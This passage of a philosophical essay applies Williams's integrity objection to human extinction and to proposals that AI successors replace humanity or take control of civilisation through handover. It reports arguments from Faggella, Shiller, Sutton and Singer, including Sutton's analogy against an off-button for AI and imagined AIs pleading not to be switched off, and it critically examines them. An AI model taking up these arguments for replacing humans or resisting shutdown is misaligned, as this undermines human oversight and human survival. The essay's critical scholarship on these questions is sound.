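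Masny may explain better than Knutzen why extinction would be bad, but his view is further from Williams's. Masny's view is a little like telling the lexicographer that he needs *some* meaningful activity and that the dictionary happens to be one. Knutzen at least starts from the endeavours that people already have "up and running".

### If someone else finished the work

Knutzen never discusses non-human successors, but much of what he says suggests that they could finish humanity's projects. He wants science to continue because understanding nature is worthwhile, and he thinks it does not matter which people continue it. If only the goal matters, successors who understood nature better than we could would leave less undone than we would. Someone who relied on this argument alone might even have a reason to let them replace us, much as George would have a reason to take the laboratory job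 if all he wanted was fewer chemical weapons.

Knutzen's comparison with a relay race complicates this. He imagines a race that lasts several lifetimes. When a team wins, all its runners share the achievement, including those who died before the finish. But if a stranger picked up the baton and finished the race, the team would not have won. Knutzen writes of future *human beings* carrying the baton and does not say what else, if anything, could count as a member of the team. A successor that had learned physics from us and cared about the same questions would seem to have a better claim to membership than an alien who had worked everything out independently.

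The chain of lights suggests a further condition. Successors who experienced nothing and cared about nothing might fill a library with correct physics that nobody would want to read. Knutzen says in a note that a collective process may be meaningful only if enough participants find it so. He could therefore deny that these successors had finished the work in the way that matters, even if their physics was complete.

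### Attachment to humanity

Scheffler proposed the agent-centred prerogative partly in response to Williams, and his later work on humanity's future is closer to Williams than Knutzen's is. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he argued that some of our strongest reasons to care about humanity's future come from our existing attachments and from a conservative disposition to preserve what we value, and do not depend on a duty to promote the good. In a review of the book, Greaves lists his four kinds of reason as interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. The first is the most surprising. We have an interest in humanity's survival because the value of many of our activities depends on humanity continuing long after we are dead.

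Scheffler had earlier imagined that everyone becomes infertile, so that nobody dies early but no one else is ever born. A chemist whose cure would take a century to develop might then see no point in continuing the work, and a lexicographer might wonder whom he was writing for. Metz (2016) reports in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race* that many commentators replied that people could still find enough meaning in doing good for themselves and those they love. Metz agrees with Scheffler that we reasonably care a great deal about humanity's future, but he thinks this is because we are attached to it, whether or not we contribute to it. A retired nurse with no unfinished work might still be horrified to learn that her grandchildren's generation will be the last.

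Knutzen complains that on Scheffler's account each generation might as well want culture to stay as it is. He admits that Scheffler can account for people who take part in science or work for a fairer society, since they will want progress. But on this account progress matters because they care about it, while Knutzen thinks it matters more directly. Williams would probably have preferred Scheffler's approach. The lexicographer works on his dictionary because he cares about the language, and he has never tried to estimate impartially which of humanity's endeavours most deserves completion. Someone who loves humanity could give a similar answer if offered a replacement for it that would do equally good work.

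How much this answer rules out depends on what she loves. Scheffler wrote that what matters to us is that the causal and temporal chain of generations continues. Crocker (2021) doubts that we care so much about being causally related to later generations in familiar ways, and argues that Scheffler's reasons would still apply if the connections were very unfamiliar. ‘Humanity’, a paper on what would count as human extinction, finds that what we mean by humanity depends on what we value about humans. Someone who mostly values curiosity and humour could presumably accept stranger descendants than someone who wants there always to be babies.

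### Debts to the dead

Patrick Kaczmarek and S. J. Beard argued in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) that it would be wrong for humanity to end itself even if everyone alive agreed to it. Doing so would wrong our forebears, some of whom gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for the good of posterity, by making those sacrifices less worthwhile. In their main example, Michael gives part of his liver to a stranger, Jeff, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies within four months. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael, although Michael never made him promise anything.

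Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objected that the argument assumes without support that people benefit from being brought into existence. She also denied that we could betray the trust of people with whom we had no agreement. She thinks my neighbours do not betray me if I give them a million dollars in the hope that they will pay for their children's education, and they buy a new kitchen instead.

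Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, replied that the neighbours do betray me but may be justified. Giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice for them, and the agent-centred prerogative may permit them to refuse. Likewise, the dead cannot oblige us to give up more for their sake than they gave up for ours. Kaczmarek and Beard assume that a good life is good for the person who has it, even if the alternative was never to exist. But the complaint they describe belongs to the dead, whose sacrifices could have led to much more, and they don't claim that possible people could complain about being left out.

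Kaczmarek and Beard think that we owe it to the dead to make the most of their sacrifices. This may seem to give humanity something like a long-standing commitment, which each generation inherits from the one before. But they think that how we should make the most of those sacrifices depends on moral reasons, not on what the dead wished or hoped for. Imagine a woman who went hungry for years so that her children could keep the family farm. If they could do more good by selling it and giving the money to strangers, this account seems to give them a reason to sell, as long as this doesn't harm them too much. She would probably be appalled. On this account, her sacrifice is a source of value to use wherever it does the most good, which is much how the utilitarian asked the lexicographer to regard his dictionary.

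### Can a species have integrity?

Humanity could have important business to finish without being committed to finishing it. Integrity in Williams's sense requires somebody who has convictions and acts on them. Some groups come fairly close to this. The dentist's quartet can decide to learn a difficult piece, turn down weddings to rehearse, and feel that a sponsor who insists on film music is asking it to become a different quartet. Its members share an aim, can settle their disagreements and can act on what they decide. Humanity has no comparable way of deciding what to do. Nobody can speak for it, and it does much that nobody ever decided it should do, such as warming the climate.

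People also want very different things. A monk, a particle physicist and a nationalist are unlikely to agree about what humanity is in the middle of doing, and some people think humanity should die out. A referee asked Knutzen whose business he meant, since for much of history only privileged people in a few cultures did science, sometimes at the expense of other people's worthwhile projects. Knutzen answered that "humanity's business" is a placeholder for all human business of the right kind. He added that people need not all share a project for its interruption to be bad, and Masny takes a similar view. This is a reasonable defence of Knutzen's claim about value. But a project that most people have never heard of can hardly be their commitment, even if it would be good for someone to finish it.

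Knutzen does not have to claim that humanity itself has commitments. He points out that a runner can want her team to win without believing in an entity called The Team that matters over and above its members. That seems right, but it also means that only the runners' integrity is at stake.

Treating humanity as a single person would be a strange way to defend Williams, who complained that utilitarianism makes people into channels for projects that may not be theirs. If humanity were committed to science and the lexicographer had to respect this by retraining as a physicist, he would be no better off than when the utilitarian sent him to write pub quizzes.

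Few people have built their lives around humanity's survival. Kaczmarek and Beard mention some who came close, including Bertrand Russell and other campaigners who tried to get arrested to draw attention to nuclear weapons. Most people assume there will be later generations. But a person can depend on something without being committed to it. A violin maker may never think about forests, but he would have to give up his craft if there were no more spruce.

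This suggests that a better way to extend Williams's argument is to start from individuals whose own commitments depend on humanity continuing. A researcher who won't live to see her question answered needs somebody to take it up, though she may not mind who. A cantor who teaches old synagogue melodies needs a congregation to sing them. A man devoted to his family line needs descendants, and other people's descendants are no substitute. A woman campaigning for her nation's independence needs the nation to exist. Some of these commitments may also be ground projects, which give people's lives much of their meaning. These people need not agree about anything, and each of them can deliberate, which humanity as a whole cannot do.

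This gives humanity uneven protection. The deepest commitment of a woman looking after her dying husband may not depend on humanity surviving into the twenty-third century, and a man who campaigns for human extinction has a commitment that counts against its survival. The utilitarian can also add up everyone's losses, as she did with the lexicographer's 30 units, and reply that they are very large but that something else would do more good. Anyone who found that answer inadequate for one lexicographer should find it inadequate here too, but the larger number of people does not make it worse.

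It also matters how humanity ends. If an asteroid destroys the Earth, the cantor's melodies will be lost, but nobody will have asked him to regard them as dispensable. Bennett, Knutzen and Scheffler were all concerned with such losses, which are equally great whether or not anyone chose them. Williams was concerned with what a person must do, and how he must think of his own life to do it. The cantor would have Williams's complaint only if someone asked him to stop teaching, or to help bring about a world with no congregations, because something better could take their place. He could then refuse on his own behalf, as George might, whether or not humanity has any commitments.

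## Humanity asked to make way for AI successors

Some people now come very close to making the request that would give the cantor grounds for his complaint. In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond human beings that we would want it to replace us. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended, as did people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and she described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

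Faggella thinks consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. Humans carry it now, but he thinks they may not be the best carriers. If AIs could spread it much further and enjoy kinds of bliss we can't imagine, he suggests that we should let them. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel he could accept human extinction because AIs have learned from human writing, so in some sense the human spirit would live on. Unlike Faggella's argument, this one apparently doesn't depend on the successors having experiences, which makes it hard to see who would benefit.

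*AI Successors Worth Creating?* finds earlier versions of this idea in Hans Moravec's work of 1988 and Marvin Minsky's of 1994. Richard Sutton, who received the Turing Award in 2025, compares AIs to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes him asking whether parents would want a button to turn a child off if it did the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". He has also appealed to the point of view of the universe. His comparison is a better argument against controlling AIs than for letting them replace us, since giving children freedom doesn't mean agreeing to be killed by them.

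Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), gave a philosophical argument for replacement:

1. We have a strong moral reason to make the world much better for future generations if this would cost us relatively little.
2. Before very long, we will plausibly be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits we choose.
3. Such creatures could have better lives than human beings would have with the same resources.
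4. So we should engineer our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them.

People readily accept the first premise when the subject is pollution, but they are thinking of making life better for their descendants. Shiller's "future generations" include creatures who would exist instead of those descendants. A man who plants an orchard for his grandchildren may not feel that he would do even better by ensuring he had no grandchildren and leaving the orchard to someone else.

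Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the usual term, “AI successionism,” covers only people who want to build autonomous AIs from scratch, which would displace us like an invasive species on an island. Many others in Silicon Valley want successors who are transformed human beings, such as people who have uploaded their minds to computers. Torres also distinguishes those who want such posthumans to replace us from those who say they want coexistence. Torres thinks coexistence would not last, because we would be useless to the posthumans and use up resources they wanted. This prediction is uncertain, since people keep plenty of animals that are no use to them, but it would be unwise to agree to coexistence without considering it.

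Nina Panickssery wrote in 2025 that she opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her own family to strangers with similar qualities. Samuel answers in Vox that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". Bernard Williams had said much the same twenty years earlier.

### Williams's benevolent aliens

In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), Williams defended the ordinary practice of giving human beings special consideration because they are human. Critics such as Peter Singer call this speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams thought they might be objecting that we claim absolute importance for our species. He replied that human beings can matter more *to us* without mattering more to the universe, which has no point of view. Or they might be objecting that "it's a human being" is not a good enough reason, and that we should appeal instead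 to properties such as rationality and self-awareness. Williams asked why those properties should count. If they count because we value them, we also value human beings. If they count because the universe is better for containing them, the critics are relying on the cosmic point of view he had already rejected.

Faggella told his audience that they could ask "the cosmic questions". If Williams was right, there are no such questions, only ones that we or other creatures might ask. A universe without consciousness would contain nobody to regret its absence. This does not show that people should care only about human beings. Williams thought that sympathy for other animals was itself a human disposition, which we have reason to extend. Someone might extend it to conscious AIs and come to care about their happiness more than about human survival. On Williams's view, neither this person nor his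 critics could appeal to the universe for support.

Towards the end of the essay, Williams imagined intelligent aliens arriving. He thought the only question about other animals is how we should treat them, because they cannot ask us to justify ourselves. Anyone who thought the same about creatures who could argue back would badly underestimate the problem. The same applies to AI successors, at least if they have interests of their own to argue for.

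Some of his aliens are easy to deal with. If they want to kill us, we defend ourselves, as we would against a tiger, without debating anybody's rights. Others are benevolent but unforgettably disgusting and would like to live with us, rather closely. The aliens that matter most are reasonable, quite good-looking and very experienced at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence leads to trouble, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our other peculiarities. Williams expected humanity to divide into collaborators and resisters, with the utilitarians among the collaborators. He then made the case harder for the collaborators:

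1. The collaborators think that people should act on moral principles they could share with any rational being, including the aliens.
2. When these principles conflict with a merely human attachment, the attachment has to give way.
3. The aliens are fair-minded and know our history well. They might conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until somebody removes us.
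4. A collaborator who was reluctant to agree could not be sure that her reluctance was not one more self-serving prejudice.
5. So the attempt to rise above the human point of view could end with her accepting the removal of humanity.

Williams did not say that the aliens would reach this conclusion, or that the collaborators would have to agree with it. But he thought only one question would be left at this point: "Which side are you on?"

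The fourth step is weaker against some collaborators than others. A Kantian might tell the aliens that it is wrong to destroy rational beings without their consent, and that this principle applies to aliens as much as to people. Her reluctance would then have a basis the aliens could recognise. A utilitarian has no such principle, so if removing us would produce the best outcome, she can only check the calculation.

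### Singer's reply

Singer accepted the conclusion in a 2009 reply, quoted in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016). He thought it far-fetched that a well-informed and far-sighted judge would ever find no alternative to removing humanity. But if there really were no alternative, he said, we should set our tribal instincts aside and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right".

In Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen said he didn't think he knew any utilitarian who would fight on the side of aliens against humans. Singer replied that he was one. He would support wise aliens if they gave full weight to human interests and still found that a better world required humans to go. Cowen then asked about aliens who were not wise, only happier than humans. Singer still supported them, because what was good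 for them would happen to be best overall.

He also told Cowen that he owes his species no particular loyalty. One can support a football team without thinking it more deserving than its opponents, but in the alien case everything is at stake. Yet loyalty seems to matter more when more is at stake. A mother's loyalty to her daughter may make little difference at a school sports day, but it matters a great deal if the house is on fire. Singer would have a stronger argument if he said that loyalty has limits. The mother may rescue her own daughter first, but she may not throw another child into the flames to do it. If saving humanity meant doing something like that to the aliens, resisters would need a better defence than loyalty.

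Singer's support for the aliens depends on several assumptions, including that human and alien happiness can be measured on a common scale. He admitted that without such a scale he would not know what to do. In the same conversation he agreed that the large language models of 2023 were not sentient. His reply therefore gives nobody a reason to make way for an AI unless there are good grounds for thinking it can be happy.

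Williams also thought that impartial concern could threaten humanity even without aliens. Utilitarians sometimes ask us to be guided by an ideal observer who takes on everybody's suffering equally. Williams thought that if we had any adequate idea of what this would be like, even for a moment, and acted on it, we would annihilate the planet. Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected that utilitarians count happiness as well as suffering. Grau defends Williams by saying that a sane and decent person who felt all that suffering would find the added pleasures little consolation. He may well be right, but that person's reaction is a doubtful guide to whether the world should continue. Similarly, a woman in a difficult labour might not be consoled by the thought of her child's happy life, but she would not be the best judge at that moment of whether to have children.

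Grau mostly discusses a 2010 essay in which Savulescu concludes that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". Savulescu still thinks people could rationally resist superior beings who tried to kill them, because self-interest gives them reasons independent of morality. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether someone with a universal morality could justify resistance in moral terms. Self-interest also gives people little reason to oppose Shiller's proposal, because the last human generation might live comfortably to ninety with each person's self-interest perfectly satisfied.

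Savulescu imagines that we discover half the human population is made of silicon. We would probably not be very bothered, and he concludes that species doesn't matter. Grau answers that we would still regard our silicon neighbours as human, because the everyday idea of a human being is not a biological one. This helps Williams, but it also means that some AI successors might count as human. A silicon neighbour who went to school with us and sat up with a dying parent has a much stronger claim to be human than a system an AI company finished last month, even if both are made of the same materials. Torres's distinction between extending humanity and displacing it may therefore matter more to Williams's argument than what the successors are made of.

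### From loyalty to integrity

The argument about the aliens differs from the integrity objection because a resister appeals to her membership of a species, which she could do even if she had no significant projects. The integrity objection, which Williams made in 1973, appeals to what a particular person has built his life around. Williams never applied that objection to AI. Singer and Savulescu do not apply it in their replies to him, nor does Grau in his defence, and Torres and Samuel criticise successionism on other grounds. Extending the objection to AI succession is therefore an inference from what Williams wrote about George, Jim and the committed man, and none of these writers makes it.

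The two arguments share a target. In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams mocked the "itinerant welfare-worker" who takes instructions from the ideal observer over a bad line and goes around "turning on and off the taps of benevolence". This figure resembles the utilitarian he described in 1973, who is a channel between everybody's projects and the best outcome.

An invented example shows how Shiller's proposal might put people in this position. Suppose a hundred people are alive now, and each would lose 10 units of well-being by belonging to the last human generation. If they have descendants, there will be ten more generations of a hundred people, each with a well-being of 50. The same resources could instead support ten generations of a hundred artificial successors.

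| Well-being of each successor | Total if humanity continues | Total if humanity makes way, after the cost to the living | What the hundred should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50,000 | 49,000 | Continue |
| 52 | 50,000 | 51,000 | Make way |
| 80 | 50,000 | 79,000 | Make way |

In all three rows, human life is equally good and the people living now care about it equally. Whether they should make way depends on how happy somebody could make the successors, and they should do so once that figure exceeds 51. Scheffler's prerogative helps very little, because letting everyone count their own loss five times raises the threshold only to 55. Shiller does not even need utilitarianism for his argument, because he asks for sacrifices only when we would lose comparatively little.

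This resembles what the utilitarian told the lexicographer. The cantor had been teaching his melodies because he loves them and wants people to go on singing them. Now he has to see that future as one use of the planet's resources, which he should give up when a better use becomes available. Some successionists describe humanity in terms that illustrate Williams's point. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who calls human beings "an intermediary step" and "a bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main one. Torres, in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), quotes Elon Musk's remark that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

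A successionist could answer that nobody is asking the cantor to do anything. Williams was concerned with George's decision whether to take a job and Jim's decision whether to shoot someone, but most people will never decide whether humanity makes way for AI. The force of the objection seems to depend on what a person is asked to do. An engineer who thinks nobody should build a successor is in much the same position as George if a laboratory offers her a job and points out that a more reckless engineer would otherwise take it. A couple who want a child are also being asked to do something definite if somebody tells them to leave the resources to AIs. The cantor may be asked only to stop objecting, which is a smaller demand. But Williams also objected to how utilitarianism requires a committed man to regard his own projects, and the cantor would have to regard his melodies in that way to agree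 that their disappearance was for the best.

### Successors who do not exist yet

Jim's prisoners are actual and present, and Williams left open how much that matters. The answer makes a large difference here, because AI successors of the kind Shiller describes do not exist. If Bennett was right that we have no obligation to create happy people, then we presumably have no obligation to create happy AIs either. A person who refused to make way would then let nobody down, unlike Jim, who would let down the twenty prisoners if he refused.

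However, the people who might sing the cantor's melodies in two hundred years do not exist either. Anyone who dismisses the successors because they are merely possible should not then complain on behalf of unborn human beings. Such a person can still appeal to the commitments of people living now, which is all the integrity objection needs. But they give up what many people think is the most obvious argument against extinction, that many good human lives would still be to come.

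The advantage would also be temporary. Once conscious AIs existed, they would be as real as the prisoners in Jim's case. There might be millions of them, and they might beg us not to switch them off. Someone who had refused to help build them because nobody would miss the chance to exist could hardly use the same argument to justify destroying them. If presence matters, the integrity objection is a better reason not to create successors than to destroy them afterwards.

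The successors might also carry on what human beings had started, and then some of the people whose commitments depend on the future would have no complaint. The researcher who will not live to see her question answered may not mind at all if an AI answers it. The cantor might mind very much if AIs sang his melodies, though he might feel differently if those AIs had buried their dead and believed in his God. Whether he would accept them as successors depends on what he cares about. The AI company researcher at Faggella's symposium thought the human spirit would survive because AIs learn from human writing, but that does not settle the question for the cantor, any more than a recording of his congregation would.

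### The successionists' own commitments

Suppose an engineer has worked for thirty years on creating a worthy successor to humanity. She has no children, thinks about little else and regards this work as what her life is for. The government tells her to stop because most people would be happier if she did. Like the lexicographer, she could complain that the government is treating what she takes most seriously as one set of satisfactions among others. Williams's objection supports her as much as it supports the cantor, and it gives no way to decide between them.

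Davis goes further and proposes that making our successors might fulfil humanity's own purpose. In her words, "man evolved to mine the silicon". This would make succession a collective project, but it illustrates why the objection should start from individuals, since most people have never heard of the project and many who have are horrified by it. Even if we could infer humanity's commitments from its history, the answer might just as easily be farming or war.

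The engineer's project differs from the cantor's in one way. If she succeeds in replacing humanity, he will have no congregation, whereas he can teach melodies for the rest of his life without preventing her from building AIs that live alongside people. It seems reasonable to ask more of someone whose project requires everyone else's to end. But this is an argument about fairness, and it would apply even if she were far more devoted to her work than he is to his.

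A more uncomfortable comparison is with groups that have defended their privileges. An aristocrat in 1789 could have said that his family's way of life was what made life worth living, and that the reformers treated it as one item in a sum. He might have been right about the reformers. Williams noticed that many critically minded people object to group loyalty in dominant groups but support it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. He said that why they do so was a good question, but he did not pursue it. Humans are the dominant group now but would be a subordinate one after handing control to AIs, so a person's loyalty to humanity might look like snobbery now but like courage after the handover.

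I think the reformers could fairly ask the aristocrat to stop living off the work of people who had as good a claim to a decent life as he did, but not to have no grandchildren so that somebody more cheerful could have the house. His attachment to his family would have been a much better answer to the second demand. Similarly, a person's commitments might justify her refusal to make way for possible AIs without justifying mistreatment of actual ones. If harmless, conscious AIs already lived among us and most people found them creepy, they would be in the position of Williams's resented minority, and the majority's discomfort would be a poor reason for removing them.

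### Being killed, being displaced and having no descendants

Successionists often speak of humanity making way for AIs without specifying how it would happen. If AIs killed everyone, this would be wrong for the reasons that killing people is usually wrong. The victims would lose the rest of their lives, and they would not have agreed to it. These reasons explain the wrong without Williams's objection, and they matter more than the interruption of the victims' projects.

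People could also survive but lose control of their future. Teslo discusses "handover", in which humanity gives an AI power over the direction of civilisation and lives on in comfort. She quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who says he would rather let a godlike AI choose the direction for itself and for humanity if we could satisfy ourselves that it was fully aligned. Many supporters of handover hope to prevent human extinction. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. He also reports that Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic supports it, but Connor Williams doubts the denial.

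Handover is close to what the managerial aliens planned before they considered removing us. The cantor could probably keep his congregation, and a gardener might not notice much difference. But a woman who has spent her life campaigning for her nation's independence would find that no nation governed itself any more, however well the AI looked after hers. Supporters of democracy would have a more general complaint, and Teslo asks what part the consent of most of humanity is supposed to play. On the integrity objection, even a vote would not restore the campaigner's project. The objection may add more here than in the case of killing, because she would go on living after the handover and would have to work out how to regard what she used to care about.

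In the gentlest case, people stop having children. Many already choose not to have any, and the cantor has no right to make them have children so that he can have a congregation. If everybody freely made this choice and left the Earth to AIs, his melodies would die out, but he would not have Williams's complaint, just as he would not in the asteroid case.

Shiller, however, says that we should *engineer* our extinction, which sounds like more than waiting to see whether people want children. Suppose a government paid couples to remain childless because AIs could make better use of the resources. A couple who did not want children could happily take the money, but a couple who longed for a daughter would be in a different position, especially if the government kept raising the payment and explaining how much happier the AI would be. They could refuse because they want a daughter and a happier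 AI would not give them one, without any theory about the importance of the human species.

The speed of the change might matter too. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *There are two moral worldviews* does not want anyone to limit where humanity might eventually go, but also wants to avoid "going too fast", losing important things and cutting lives short, and suspects that people differ mainly in the speed they find comfortable. Many commitments could survive a slow change but not a sudden one. If each generation altered itself a little and brought up the next, the cantor's pupils could adapt the melodies to voices he would not have recognised, much as earlier cantors presumably did. Nobody in the sequence would need to regard what they had inherited as dispensable, although the last singers might be very unlike the first.

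None of this shows that humanity should always refuse to make way. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, although shooting would go against something Jim cares about deeply. A similar case could arise with AI. Suppose a disease has made everyone infertile. The last generation could build conscious successors who would live well, look after the old people and remember them. A woman who has campaigned against AI successors all her life is the only engineer who can finish the work. Humanity will die out whatever she does, just as the prisoner Jim shoots would have died anyway, and the other survivors are begging her to help.

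Many people who agree with Williams about George would think she should help. She could decide to help because of the frightened old people in front of her, without believing that humanity was only ever a stage on the way to something better. If she changed her mind at the last moment, her friends might plead or be angry with her, but it would be odd for them to say she had miscalculated.
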